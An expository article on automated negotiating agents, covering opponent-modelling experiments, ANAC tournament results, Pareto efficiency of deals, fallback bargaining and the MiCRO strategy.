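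Each version negotiated with eight opponents. Three were cooperative: two fast conceders and an agent that works through all its offers from best to worst. The later agent MiCRO refined that last strategy, also without a model. The other five were competitive: a hardliner, a slow conceder, and the competition agents Gahboninho, HardHeaded and IAMcrazyHaggler. The seven scenarios ranged from the laptop sale, with 27 possible offers, to a travel scenario with 188,160. Matches ran under two protocols, one with a three-minute clock and one in rounds, with no time limit within a round. The 17,920 matches, an average of five for each combination of model, version, opponent, scenario and protocol, took nearly two months of computing on one machine.

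| Model | Utility, three minutes | Pareto distance | Utility, unlimited thinking | Pareto distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.7285 | 0.0007 | 0.7235 | 0.0010 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.0017 | 0.7196 | 0.0029 |
| Agent X (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.0015 | 0.7191 | 0.0023 |
| N.A.S.H. (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.0018 | 0.7192 | 0.0028 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.0069 | 0.7111 | 0.0073 |
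| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.0068 | 0.7199 | 0.0026 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.0059 | 0.7050 | 0.0066 |
| Scalable (Bayesian) | 0.7077 | 0.0071 | 0.7124 | 0.0063 |

Under time pressure, a perfect model of the other agent's preferences raised the agent's utility by 0.016, or about 2 per cent, and the best learned model raised it by 0.0135. With unlimited thinking time, the gains were 0.0185 and 0.0149. In both cases, the best learned model achieved more than 80 per cent of the perfect model's gain, which is a large share for methods as simple as counting.

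The frequency models did better than the Bayesian ones. Speed explains part of this. An agent completed about 4,800 rounds per match with the scalable Bayesian model, compared with 7,350 without a model. The Smith model was just as slow, and it went from mediocre under a time limit to the best learned model when computation time did not count. But the Bayesian models still lagged with unlimited time, so their assumptions about the opponent must also have hurt their performance. Against the agent that works through its offers in order, the scalable model scored 0.0535 lower than no model, its worst result by far. That opponent's demands fall at a rate that depends on how many offers it has to get through, so a model based on a constant concession per round probably fits it badly.

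Baarslag and colleagues write that online models did significantly better on all the quality measures. Their figures support this for the three good frequency models, but both Bayesian models and the Smith model left deals further from the frontier than having no model did when negotiations were limited by time.

The gains also varied widely between opponents. Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler account for 84 per cent of the perfect model's advantage, with gains of 0.068 and 0.040 respectively, while the gains against the two fast conceders were only 0.001 and 0.002. Baarslag and colleagues had expected models to help most against competitive opponents, and they conclude that this holds at least for consistently competitive ones without a model of their own. HardHeaded was an exception, which they attribute to its own good model, because that model already leads it to make Pareto-optimal offers.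 The slow conceder is harder to reconcile with this conclusion, since it has no model and the gain against it was just 0.0015.

The gain varied as much between scenarios as between opponents. Nearly all of the perfect model's gain came from three of the seven scenarios: Travel (0.041), an employment contract (roughly 0.035) and the grocery scenario (roughly 0.03). These figures are worked out from the averages for small, medium and large scenarios. The three scenarios have either very many offers or offers scattered far from the frontier, and the employment contract has a fair amount of both. The gain of the four best models correlated with the average distance of offers from the frontier (0.78) and with the number of offers (0.63), but only weakly with the degree of opposition between the two sides (0.26). With seven scenarios, these correlations are only suggestive.

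### What a perfect model can't remove

Even without a model, the deals were on average only 0.0059 from the Pareto frontier, while the average offer in these seven scenarios is about 0.28 from it, roughly fifty times as far. Concession looks much worse in the contract example, where half of the random deals were dominated, but the agents there had only three proposals each. With several thousand rounds, an agent can try many offers at each level of utility before it lowers its target, and the other side can accept one that is good enough. This works less well in Travel, where even two new offers in each of 7,350 rounds would cover less than 8 per cent of the possibilities, and a model helped most there. People who negotiate with ten offers each can't make up for not knowing what the other side wants in this way, though they can talk to each other.

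The perfect model removed 88 per cent of the shortfall, measured by Pareto distance, when time was limited and 85 per cent when agents had unlimited time to think. The best learned models removed about 75 and 65 per cent respectively. These distances cover only agreements, and Baarslag and colleagues did not include the agreement rate among their six measures, so some of the improvement in utility may come from deals that would otherwise not have happened.

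In principle, a buyer that knew the seller's preferences perfectly could ensure that every offer it makes is Pareto optimal. Among all offers that meet its target, it would propose the one worth most to the seller, breaking ties in its own favour. Any offer that dominated this one would also meet the target and be at least as good for the seller, so the buyer would have proposed it instead.

The tested agent could miss the frontier even if it knew the other agent's utilities perfectly, because it considered only offers worth about its target rather than all offers worth at least that much. In the contract example, a buyer with a target of 0.6 that considers only offers worth between 0.55 and 0.65 finds just one, middle/long. It would propose this contract although early/short is better for both agents. Searching all offers worth at least the target avoids this mistake but takes longer when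 there are many offers.

The buyer may also accept an offer from the seller without using what it knows about the seller's preferences. If the seller has no model and proposes middle/middle, a buyer whose target has fallen to 0.5 accepts, even though it could have countered with early/short, which it knows the seller prefers to middle/middle. Countering carries almost no risk if the buyer has a perfect model and a round to spare, but a buyer with a learned model could be wrong about the seller and lose a deal it could have accepted.

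The model's effect on utility is small for a different reason. As with trade-offs by similarity, the whole benefit of the better offer goes to the other side, and the agent gains only if the other side accepts sooner or accepts when it otherwise would not have. On average, agents reached agreement after 48.3 per cent of the available time with the perfect model and 50.2 per cent without a model. An agent that concedes steadily from a utility of 1 to 0 gains about 0.019 by stopping that much earlier, close to the 0.016 that Baarslag and colleagues measured.

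The average deal was 0.272 away from the Nash bargaining solution without a model and 0.244 away with the perfect model. Nearly all of the remaining 0.244 is distance along the Pareto frontier, where one agent has got more than the other, rather than a result of dominated offers. Where on the frontier the agents end up depends on who concedes faster, and in these tests the concession curve determined that before the first offer.

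## How close tournament agents come to the frontier

The tests of opponent models fixed how fast the agent conceded and varied only the model. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), each team decides how hard its agent bargains, and agents are scored mainly on the utility they earn for their own side. Most of the deals these agents make are close to the Pareto frontier, but many of their negotiations end without a deal.

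### Rules and scoring

Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University started ANAC in 2010, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2010 2015*. It had 7 participants that year and has had more than 850 in total since (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026, *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*).

Eighteen teams entered in 2011. After 16,524 qualifying negotiations, the best eight agents went on to the final, which used eight scenarios, one from each finalist. Every pair of agents met twice in every scenario, once in each role, for 448 negotiations in total. Baarslag and colleagues later ran the final 30 times to reduce the effect of chance, and the 2011 figures below come from those runs. An agent's score was its average utility over all its negotiations, with a failed negotiation counting as 0. Agents never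 met copies of themselves, and each started fresh in every negotiation, so it couldn't use what it had learned from earlier opponents.

The organisers usually add a new difficulty each year. Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, list discount factors in 2011, private reservation values in 2012, learning from earlier negotiations in 2013, and very large scenarios with complex preferences in 2014.

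### Failed negotiations in the 2022 league

The most recent Pareto distances for a whole field of competition agents come from a rerun of the 2022 league by Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*. The 19 agents could store information about an opponent and use it when they met again, and the organisers generated the scenarios at random. One team had corrected its agent after the competition, so the ranking differs slightly from the official one. The table shows eight of the agents:

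| Agent | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Total | Agreement rate | Pareto distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 0.696 | 1.435 | 89.1% | 0.113 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.721 | 0.740 | 1.461 | 94.5% | 0.069 |
| SuperAgent | 0.721 | 0.595 | 1.316 | 81.2% | 0.185 |
| RGAgent | 0.707 | 0.750 | 1.457 | 88.6% | 0.111 |
| CompromisingAgent | 0.698 | 0.802 | 1.500 | 95.3% | 0.051 |
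| Agent007 | 0.660 | 0.851 | 1.511 | 99.0% | 0.036 |
| AgentFish | 0.590 | 0.911 | 1.501 | 99.7% | 0.033 |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.913 | 57.4% | 0.418 |

ChargingBoul earned the most for itself but came only sixth on Pareto distance. Most of its distance comes from failed negotiations, as with the HardlinerParty agent in the first section. LearningAgent, which is not shown, failed in 25.9 per cent of its negotiations and had a distance of 0.248, so each failure can have added at most 0.96 on average.

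If every failure added 0.95, ChargingBoul's failures would account for 0.104 of its distance of 0.113, and its deals for 0.009. AgentFish almost never failed, so nearly all of its 0.033 comes from its deals. ChargingBoul's average distance was more than three times AgentFish's, but its deals were closer to the frontier as long as a failure adds more than about 0.8. If a failure adds 0.95, no agent's deals, among the 19 agents, averaged more than about 0.04 from the frontier.

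Agents failed to reach a deal in 18.4 per cent of negotiations. A deal was worth about 0.79 to each side on average, and 0.69 in the scenarios where the two sides were most opposed. These failures therefore lowered each agent's average result by between 0.13 and 0.15 per negotiation, several times the distance between a typical deal and the frontier.

ChargingBoul failed to reach a deal in one of every nine negotiations, but it still outscored AgentFish because it earned about 0.83 per deal, compared with AgentFish's 0.59. The failed negotiations also hurt its opponents, but their losses didn't lower ChargingBoul's score.

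### A stubborn winner

The 2011 final shows the same pattern. Baarslag and colleagues published the average score of each agent against each of the others, from which one can work out how much the opponents earned as well:

| Agent | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Total | Utility against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| Gahboninho | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
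| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.53 | 0.78 |
| AgentK2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.34 | 0.62 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.59 |

HardHeaded won, but the combined total for both sides in its negotiations was only the sixth highest. The cause was its slow concession rather than poor offers, since its frequency model steers it towards offers that the other side should like. Baarslag and colleagues measured how far each agent moved from its own favourite outcome towards its opponent's. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, HardHeaded moved 4 per cent of the way and IAMhaggler2011 moved 42 per cent. Differences in this measure explained 86 per cent of the variation in agents' scores against such an opponent.

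A stubborn agent does well only if its opponent concedes. HardHeaded scored 0.91 against IAMhaggler2011, which scored 0.61. When HardHeaded met a copy of itself, each side scored 0.58, and in the electricity scenario the two never reached a deal. Two copies of IAMhaggler2011 scored 0.78 each, more than HardHeaded's winning average. But a team that expects to meet IAMhaggler2011 does better to enter HardHeaded, and a team that expects to meet HardHeaded does slightly better to enter IAMhaggler2011. Game theorists call this structure the hawk–dove game.

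Baarslag and colleagues also examined what would happen if teams could keep switching to whichever strategy most improved their own score. With eight entrants choosing among the top three strategies, the switching stops at one of two line-ups. Ninety-two per cent of the possible starting line-ups lead to the one in which everyone uses Gahboninho and earns 0.71. In the other, six use HardHeaded and two use IAMhaggler2011, for an average of 0.66. All eight would be better off if they all used IAMhaggler2011, but each would then have a reason to switch, so the choice of agent, like a negotiation, can end in a dominated outcome.

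The ranking left out matches between copies of the same agent, which helped HardHeaded. With those matches included, Gahboninho would have won with 0.736, ahead of HardHeaded with 0.727. The organisers thought that including them would bias the ranking. They might well matter to someone choosing an agent for real use, since a successful agent is likely to meet copies of itself.

### Where the scenario makes the difference

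How far the 2011 finalists fell short of the Nash bargaining solution depended heavily on the scenario. The gap is clearest in scenarios without a discount factor, where delay does not reduce utility. In the car scenario, the finalists averaged a utility of 0.89, compared with about 0.94 at the Nash solution. In the electricity scenario, they averaged 0.48, compared with about 0.69.

ValueModelAgent caused much of the loss in the electricity scenario. It refuses any offer worth less than 0.7 to it and averaged 0.037 there, which suggests that it reached agreement in only about one negotiation in twenty. It never reached a deal with HardHeaded, another stubborn agent. The negotiations without ValueModelAgent averaged about 0.62 per agent, still short of 0.69, probably because other stubborn pairs also failed to agree.

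In Nice or Die, every possible deal is Pareto optimal, so a measure based only on completed deals would show no inefficiency. But the finalists averaged 0.41 each, while two agents that always agreed on one of the selfish outcomes would have averaged 0.58. The difference came from failed negotiations and deals on the "nice" outcome.

Dominated deals should be most common in the grocery scenario, because its offers lie furthest from the frontier on average. An agreement there could give the two agents an average of 0.867, but the finalists earned 0.73. That gap includes value lost to delay. Even the best possible deal would have been worth 0.73 if the agents had made it 82 per cent of the way to the deadline, so the scores alone can't show how many deals were dominated.

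Baarslag and colleagues give some evidence that tough agents missed joint gains in the groceries scenario. When they repeated the switching exercise for this scenario alone, using all eight strategies, just over half of the starting line-ups ended with everyone using IAMhaggler2011. The rest led to a cycle among tougher strategies, whose negotiations produced a lower total. Baarslag and colleagues argue that more cooperative agents explore more of the offer space, while tough agents may rarely reach offers that are good for both sides.

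With the random scenarios of 2022, one can look at the effect of shape more systematically. Renting divided them into thirds, once by the degree of opposition and once by the average distance of their offers from the frontier:

| | Agreement rate | Average utility of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Low opposition | 93% | 0.877 |
| Medium opposition | 83% | 0.784 |
| High opposition | 68% | 0.690 |
| Offers close to the frontier | 72% | 0.720 |
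| Medium | 83% | 0.793 |
| Offers far from the frontier | 91% | 0.857 |

The agents did best in the scenarios where offers were most scattered, even though those scenarios have the most room for dominated deals. The nine-offer contract suggests why. Some of its offers are dominated only because the buyer and seller have different priorities, but that difference also makes early/short a deal that both sides like. The 2022 agents seem to have found enough deals like this to benefit.

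Agents could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, and Baarslag and colleagues note that several finalists picked random offers above their target. The results for small and medium scenarios therefore depend partly on this speed. Baarslag and colleagues suggest a minimum delay between offers, since real networks would not allow such a pace.

### Offer spaces too large to search

In 2014 the organisers made exhaustive search impossible. The scenarios had 10, 30 or 50 issues with ten values each, so the largest had 10⁵⁰ possible offers. Even at a million look-ups a second, an agent could check less than 2 per cent of the offers in the smallest scenario in three minutes.

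The utilities were also no longer weighted sums. Each utility function consisted of regions in the offer space, each with its own value, and an offer was worth the sum of the values of the regions that contained it. In one example from Aydoğan and colleagues, an offer inside two overlapping regions is worth 5 + 10 = 15, while an offer inside only the first is worth 5. An agent couldn't inspect the regions and could only look up the value of one offer at a time.

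The finalists needed ways to search for offers that were good under their own preferences. Gangster used a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good offers to make new ones. AgentM used simulated annealing, which changes an offer at random and sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a local peak.

AgentM won the final on both measures, its own utility (0.755) and the two sides' combined utility (1.645). DoNA came second on its own utility, with 0.742, but eighth of ten on combined utility, with 1.474. In half of the scenarios each side's reservation value was 0.75, so an agent that refused a deal often lost little. DoNA chose its strategy based on the reservation value and the discount factor.

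In the final, agents' average Pareto distance and average total utility had a correlation of −0.9994. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that an agent gets a high total by finding the frontier and reaching agreement often. But the correlation is nearly perfect partly because a failed negotiation or a poor deal both lowers the total and raises the distance.

After the competition, the researchers ran five of the finalists through 108 new scenarios, for a total of 21,600 negotiations. The last three columns show the Pareto distance by the number of issues:

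| Agent | Own utility | Total | Pareto distance | 2 issues | 10 issues | 50 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangster | 0.543 | 1.057 | 0.117 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.177 |
| AgentM | 0.511 | 1.056 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| WhaleAgent | 0.490 | 1.046 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.088 | 0.145 |
| E2Agent | 0.478 | 0.936 | 0.180 | 0.214 | 0.127 | 0.198 |
| DoNA | 0.353 | 0.652 | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.217 | 0.445 |

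The three best agents' distance from the frontier rose from about 0.09 with ten issues to between 0.145 and 0.177 with fifty, so size matters once agents can't sample the space well. But even with two issues, the distances ranged from 0.084 to 0.384. A two-issue scenario has only 100 offers, which an agent can look up almost instantly, so these losses must come from the bargaining itself rather than the difficulty of searching, probably in large part from failed negotiations.

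The distances for the three best agents also varied with the number of regions. They were between 0.120 and 0.151 with one region per agent, but about 0.09 with 50 regions. If each agent has only one region and the two don't overlap, one side gets everything it wants and the other gets nothing. This choice is even harsher than the one in Nice or Die, and it doesn't depend on the number of offers.

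DoNA dropped from second place in the final to last in these tests, which Aydoğan and colleagues attribute to the different opponents and scenarios. The new scenarios varied the issues and regions, but not the reservation value and discount factor around which DoNA's designers had built its strategy.

Nobody can check 10⁵⁰ offers one by one, so the distances for the largest scenarios presumably use an estimated frontier. Agents can now search much larger spaces than in 2014. BIDS, an algorithm by Koca, Jonker and Baarslag, handles up to 10²⁵⁰ possible offers on ordinary hardware. It answers the three kinds of search query that 87 per cent of the competition's agents rely on most. Faster search helps an agent find offers that suit it, but the agent must still work out which of them the other side prefers.

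### Other ways to score agents

An agent's average utility reflects joint gains only to the extent that the agent gets a share of them, and it also depends on which other agents enter. When Renting ranked the agents in all 524,268 possible groups of two or more from the 19 agents of 2022, every agent came first in at least one group.

For the 2011 tournament, the organisers considered ranking agents by the number of matches won. But an agent could then gain by hurting its opponent, even if it also hurt itself, for example by delaying a deal that loses value over time.

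A score based on the total utility of both sides rewards joint gains. *ChargingBoul* (2025) reports that the competition used such a score alongside the agent's own utility in 2014 and 2022. In the rerun, Agent007 had the highest total but came only eighth on its own utility. AgentFish had the second-highest total but came sixteenth on its own utility, earning 0.59 for itself and 0.91 for its opponents, so few users would want it to negotiate for them.

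The main league of 2025 scored agents on their own utility and their distance from the Nash bargaining solution. One agent in each match negotiated with several others in turn, like the job hunter with several employers. The two winners, RUFL and SAC Agent, earned more than 0.7 in this central role but less than 0.1 in the other, for a final score of 0.399 each. The published results include neither agreement rates nor Pareto distances. Pareto distance would also be harder to interpret here, because a job hunter accepts only the best offer, so a dominated deal with one employer does no harm if the hunter works for another.

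For the 2026 league, Aydoğan and colleagues announced a plan to reward agents both for the deals they make and for how well they deceive their opponents. An agent might then have a reason to bluff even when bluffing gets it a worse deal, as it did for the seller who pretended to care about the delivery date.

The competition's format may also favour stubborn agents more than a real market would. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) points out that each session is isolated and involves either two agents or a small fixed group. The organisers don't systematically vary the number of rivals, and no later stage can discard a deal. In a market, a buyer facing HardHeaded could go to another seller.

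## Working down an ordered list of offers

Most tournament agents try to estimate the other side's preferences, but two agents can reach the Pareto frontier without doing so. Each agent ranks all possible offers from its own best to worst. Both then propose offers in that order, one at a time, until there is an offer that both have proposed. The agents need only these rankings, not utility functions.

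### Reading two lists in step

In the nine-offer contract, the buyer and the seller meet at the third step:

| Step | Buyer proposes | Seller proposes | Proposed by both so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | early/long | late/short | none |
| 2 | early/middle | middle/short | none |
| 3 | early/short | early/short | early/short |

The procedure also works if the buyer and the seller have the same weights. If both put 0.8 on delivery and 0.2 on warranty, the seller's list would be the buyer's list in reverse. The two would first meet at the fifth step, on middle/middle, which is Pareto optimal in that case.

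The deal is at least weakly Pareto optimal if each agent goes down its list without skipping anything and accepts any offer at least as good as the next one on its own list. Suppose they agree on an offer p although both prefer another offer q. The agent that proposed p had already proposed q, which is higher on its list. The agent that accepted p had also proposed q, because otherwise its next offer would have been better than p and it would have rejected p. But when the second of them proposed q, the other had already proposed it and would have accepted. The negotiation would have ended with q, so no such offer can exist. If neither agent is indifferent between any two offers, the deal is also Pareto optimal in the full sense.

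The proof holds even if the agents move at different speeds. If the buyer stops after offering early/long and early/middle while the seller keeps going, they meet at the seller's sixth offer, early/middle, worth 0.9 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller. That deal is Pareto optimal too. The agents reach the frontier because they skip no offers, and their relative speed determines where on it they end up.

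When both sides move down their lists in lockstep, game theorists call the procedure fallback bargaining. It picks an offer whose worse rank on the two lists is as good as possible. With nine offers, two agents reach a deal by the fifth step, because two sets of five offers out of nine must overlap. Three agents may need seven steps, so their deal can be as low as seventh on one agent's list.

If the agents submit their own rankings, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose one colleague prefers Monday to Tuesday for a meeting, the other prefers Tuesday to Monday, and both like Friday least. By the second step, both lists contain Monday and Tuesday, so they toss a coin. If the first colleague falsely ranks Friday second, only Monday is on both lists at that point, so Monday is chosen. But if both colleagues falsely rank Friday second, they get Friday.

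In the contract example, neither side can gain by such a lie if the other is honest. Early/middle is sixth on the seller's list, so to get it the buyer would have to fill the first five places on its own list with offers outside the seller's first five, and there are only four of those. In the declaration game, where the agents stated weights, the buyer did get early/middle by lying.

Self-interested agents may reach the same result even if nobody makes them follow their lists. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, studied a protocol in which two agents take turns making any offer they like, but no offer can be made twice. If they reject every other offer, the last one becomes the deal, and both prefer any deal to none. With nine possible offers, each agent can reject four, so it can always avoid its four worst. In the contract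 example, this rules out everything except early/short and middle/middle, whatever the agents know about each other.

Hazon and colleagues prove that when the agents know each other's rankings, the equilibrium deal is always one that fallback bargaining could produce after excluding deals worse than failure. In the contract example, the equilibrium deal is early/short. They also tested the protocol on 150 people who could see both rankings. The participants tended to reach the equilibrium deal, even though they often departed from the equilibrium strategy.

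### The MiCRO strategy

In an ordinary negotiation, nothing forces the two sides to move in step. Dave de Jonge designed a strategy that keeps step by itself and published it in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022). The name stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". The agent ranks all offers before the negotiation and then does the following on every turn:

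1. Count the different offers received so far (n) and the different offers made so far (m).
2. If m ≤ n, set the limit at the next offer on the list. Otherwise, set it at the last new offer made.
3. Accept the other side's latest offer if it is at least as good as the limit and worth at least the reservation value.
4. If not, and if m ≤ n, propose the next offer on the list, unless it is worth less than the reservation value.
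5. In all other cases, repeat an earlier offer, chosen at random.

If the buyer and the seller both use MiCRO and the buyer opens, they propose early/long, late/short, early/middle, middle/short and early/short in turn. The seller accepts early/short because it is the next offer on the seller's own list.

MiCRO resembles a tit-for-tat strategy, but it counts the other side's offers and ignores how good they are because, De Jonge argues, an agent that can't see the other side's utilities can't tell how much utility the other side gave up in an offer. The reactive rule described earlier lowered the seller's target by 0.14 after the buyer merely traded one issue for another. A MiCRO seller would have moved one offer down its list.

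### What the 2024 theorem requires

De Jonge defines the balance set as the offers that the two lists share at the step where they first meet, and the balance values as the utilities that this set guarantees to each side. In the contract example the balance set is early/short alone, and both balance values are 0.8. In a 2024 paper, *Theoretical properties of the MiCRO negotiation strategy*, de Jonge proved that under certain conditions MiCRO is optimal among what the paper calls consistent strategies. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* describes these conditions as typical of the competition. There are four:

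1. Both balance values are above the reservation values.
2. The offers in the balance set are Pareto optimal, and not just weakly so.
3. The agents have enough time to reach the balance set.
4. The opponent is consistent.

A consistent agent never rejects an offer that is at least as good for it as one it has already proposed. After rejecting an offer, it doesn't propose or accept anything worse until it has proposed the rejected offer itself. A seller who turns down 75 dollars and then asks for 50 is inconsistent.

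To see why consistency matters, suppose that the seller uses MiCRO and the buyer wants more than early/short, its third choice, which is worth 0.8 to it. The seller proposes early/short on its third turn and the buyer rejects it. If the buyer is consistent, everything it proposes, before or after the rejection, must be worth more than 0.8 to it. Only early/long and early/middle are, so the buyer runs out of new offers after two. The seller never gets more than one new offer ahead, so it stops at its third. The buyer can then only go back to early/short or leave without a deal, so it does best to behave like MiCRO from the start.

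An inconsistent buyer may be able to do better by making offers it doesn't want. Suppose the agents could also choose a tenth contract that is worthless to both. The buyer proposes early/long, late/long, middle/long and the worthless contract, then early/middle twice. The seller counts five new offers and answers each with the next one on its list, ending with middle/middle. When the buyer repeats early/middle, that contract is next on the seller's list, so the seller accepts. The buyer gets 0.9 because the seller moved down its list in response to a worthless offer.

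With only the original nine offers, the buyer is one offer short. Larger scenarios contain plenty of offers that neither side wants, so the trick should be easier there. But the buyer has to know which offers the seller dislikes, or the seller might accept one that the buyer doesn't want.

The second condition concerns ties. Suppose a buyer most wants delivery on Monday and is indifferent between Tuesday and Wednesday, while the seller prefers Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. The seller proposes Wednesday, the buyer counters with Monday, the seller moves on to Tuesday, and the buyer accepts. Wednesday would have been better for the seller and no worse for the buyer. The buyer could have avoided this by proposing Wednesday instead of accepting Tuesday, because the seller had already offered Wednesday. A MiCRO agent would prevent some dominated deals, without getting a worse deal itself,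 if it checked before accepting an offer whether its opponent had already proposed another that it likes equally well.

The third condition is necessary because MiCRO does not take the deadline into account. If the deadline comes before the agents reach a common offer, the negotiation fails, even if one more offer would have produced an agreement.

### When one side reaches its limit first

The first condition excludes a common failure. Suppose the buyer has another supplier whose contract is worth 0.85 to it, while the seller's reservation value is 0.3. The buyer proposes early/long and early/middle, then starts repeating itself because it would accept nothing else. The seller proposes late/short, middle/short and early/short, sees no new offers, and starts repeating itself too. The negotiation fails, although early/middle would have given the buyer 0.9 and the seller 0.4.

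The seller could have reached that deal by continuing alone to the sixth offer on its list. But the seller can't tell a buyer with a good alternative from one that is just being stubborn, and if it continued alone with every buyer that stopped early, all buyers would have a reason to stop early. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem describes this conflict for a sale with money, and MiCRO resolves it by giving up some worthwhile deals.

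Suppose a buyer and a seller negotiate a price between 0 and 1 on a fine scale, and each agent's limit is uniformly distributed over that range, as in the Chatterjee–Samuelson game. The buyer starts at 0 and moves up while the seller starts at 1 and moves down at the same speed, so they would meet at ½. If either reaches its limit before that, both stop. A sale therefore takes place only if the buyer's limit is at least ½ and the seller's is at most ½, just as it would if the price were fixed at ½.

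A sale happens in a quarter of all cases, with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8. Perfect trade would produce 1/6, so two MiCRO agents secure 75 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 84 per cent in the Chatterjee–Samuelson game. They miss half of the worthwhile sales, but neither agent has a reason to hide its limit, because stopping early can't improve the price and can lose the sale.

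### Balanced and lopsided scenarios

Even when both sides can reach the balance set, the deal may be much better for one of them. MiCRO counts positions on a list, and these depend on which offers the scenario's designers include. Suppose the buyer could also ask for early/long with any one of four free gifts, and that the buyer likes each of these offers slightly more than plain early/long while the seller likes each slightly less. The buyer now ranks five offers above early/middle, so early/middle is sixth on both lists, while early/short has dropped to seventh on the buyer's. The four extra offers move the deal to early/middle, even though the seller would never have accepted any of them.

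De Jonge gives a condition under which this doesn't happen. If both lists have the same number of offers at least as good as a given Pareto-optimal offer, that offer's utilities are the balance values. Early/short meets this condition in the original contract, with three such offers on each list. A scenario is balanced if the balance values are close to the utilities of the Nash bargaining solution.

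Many of the competition's scenarios are balanced. In the 2022 paper, de Jonge examined the 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, with reservation values set to 0. In 29 of them, each agent's balance value was within 0.1 of its utility at the Nash solution, and in 20 it was within 0.05. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for this. In the 2024 follow-up, only six of the ten real-world scenarios were within 0.1. Ten scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but the drop suggests that MiCRO's competition results may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

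Renting measured balance in the random scenarios of the 2022 competition, which had between 200 and 10,000 offers each. The measure was the gap between the highest possible total utility and the total that two MiCRO agents would reach. The gap was at most 0.05 in 62 per cent of the 2022 scenarios, compared with 80 per cent of those from 2012 and 2013. It was exactly zero in about a third of the 2022 scenarios. Renting does not explain why random scenarios should be so balanced.

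In Nice or Die, two MiCRO agents would always agree on the nice outcome, which is second on both lists and gives each agent 0.3. The scenario treats the two sides identically, but it counts as badly unbalanced whether the benchmark is the Nash solution or the highest total, because both favour the selfish outcomes.

Balance was also a weak guide to difficulty. All the 2022 agents together averaged 0.689 in the most balanced third of the scenarios and 0.611 in the least balanced third, with agreement rates of 84 and 79 per cent. Opposition between the two sides had a much larger effect.

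### How MiCRO did against other agents

De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top agents of four earlier competitions, with the usual three-minute deadline. The averages include matches between copies of the same agent:

| Opponents | Scenarios | MiCRO's average | Best rival's average | MiCRO against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | AgentLG, 0.66 | 0.790 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | MetaAgent, 0.65 | 0.745 |
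| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | Beta One, 0.654 | 0.745 |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | AgentGG, 0.75 | 0.753 |

The comparisons with the 2012 and 2013 agents are the fairest, because those agents were designed for the same kind of negotiation. The 2018 agents came from a contest with three-party negotiations, and the 2019 agents from one in which agents knew only part of their own preferences. When matches between copies of the same agent were excluded, MiCRO only tied with AgentLG. MiCRO's lead is small in most of these tests, but its rivals used elaborate opponent models and it used none.

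De Jonge concludes that if such a simple strategy can match the best agents, the standard scenarios are a poor test of the value of opponent modelling, and that researchers should use harder ones or at least compare new agents with MiCRO. De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to negotiation and didn't intend MiCRO for practical use.

MiCRO then entered the competition, coming ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. In Renting's rerun of the 2022 league, a corrected agent moved ahead of it and it came tenth. It earned 0.640 on average, reached agreement in 70.9 per cent of negotiations and had a Pareto distance of 0.291.

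Nearly all of that distance must come from failures. If each failure added 0.95, as assumed earlier for the other agents, MiCRO's deals were on average only about 0.02 from the frontier. They weren't exactly on it, partly because the proof of Pareto optimality requires both agents to go through their lists in order, and most of MiCRO's opponents didn't. The deals were worth about 0.90 to MiCRO and 0.73 to the other side.

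Its results varied enormously from opponent to opponent:

| Opponent | MiCRO's utility | Opponent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFish | 0.875 | 0.715 |
| ChargingBoul | 0.822 | 0.764 |
| MiCRO | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| SuperAgent | 0.657 | 0.607 |
| SmartAgent | 0.206 | 0.181 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.104 | 0.085 |

MiCRO concedes only in reply to new offers, so an opponent that saves its concessions for the last few seconds leaves it near the top of its list. ProcrastinAgent seems, from its name, to be such an agent. Some opponents were also slow. GEAAgent's negotiations averaged 31 offers, too few to get far down a list of thousands.

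The best agent may be different if users choose their agents strategically instead of meeting every agent equally often. Renting calculated the best choice against each agent. Against MiCRO, the best choice was MiCRO itself, with 0.820, ahead of ChargingBoul with 0.764. SuperAgent was also the best choice against itself, but it earned only 0.767. These were the only two cases in which both sides could use the same agent and neither would gain by switching, apart from mixtures of agents, which all earned less. A user who expects others to pick the strongest agent could therefore do well with MiCRO, but a user who has to negotiate with every kind of agent would do better with ChargingBoul.

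Eleven of the 19 agents adapted to opponents they had met before, and some gained a lot from it. When Renting erased the agents' records after every negotiation, DreamTeam109Agent dropped from third place to seventeenth. Renting suggests that learning helps mainly when there are weak opponents to exploit, which would explain why MiCRO, which never learns, does comparatively well among strong ones.

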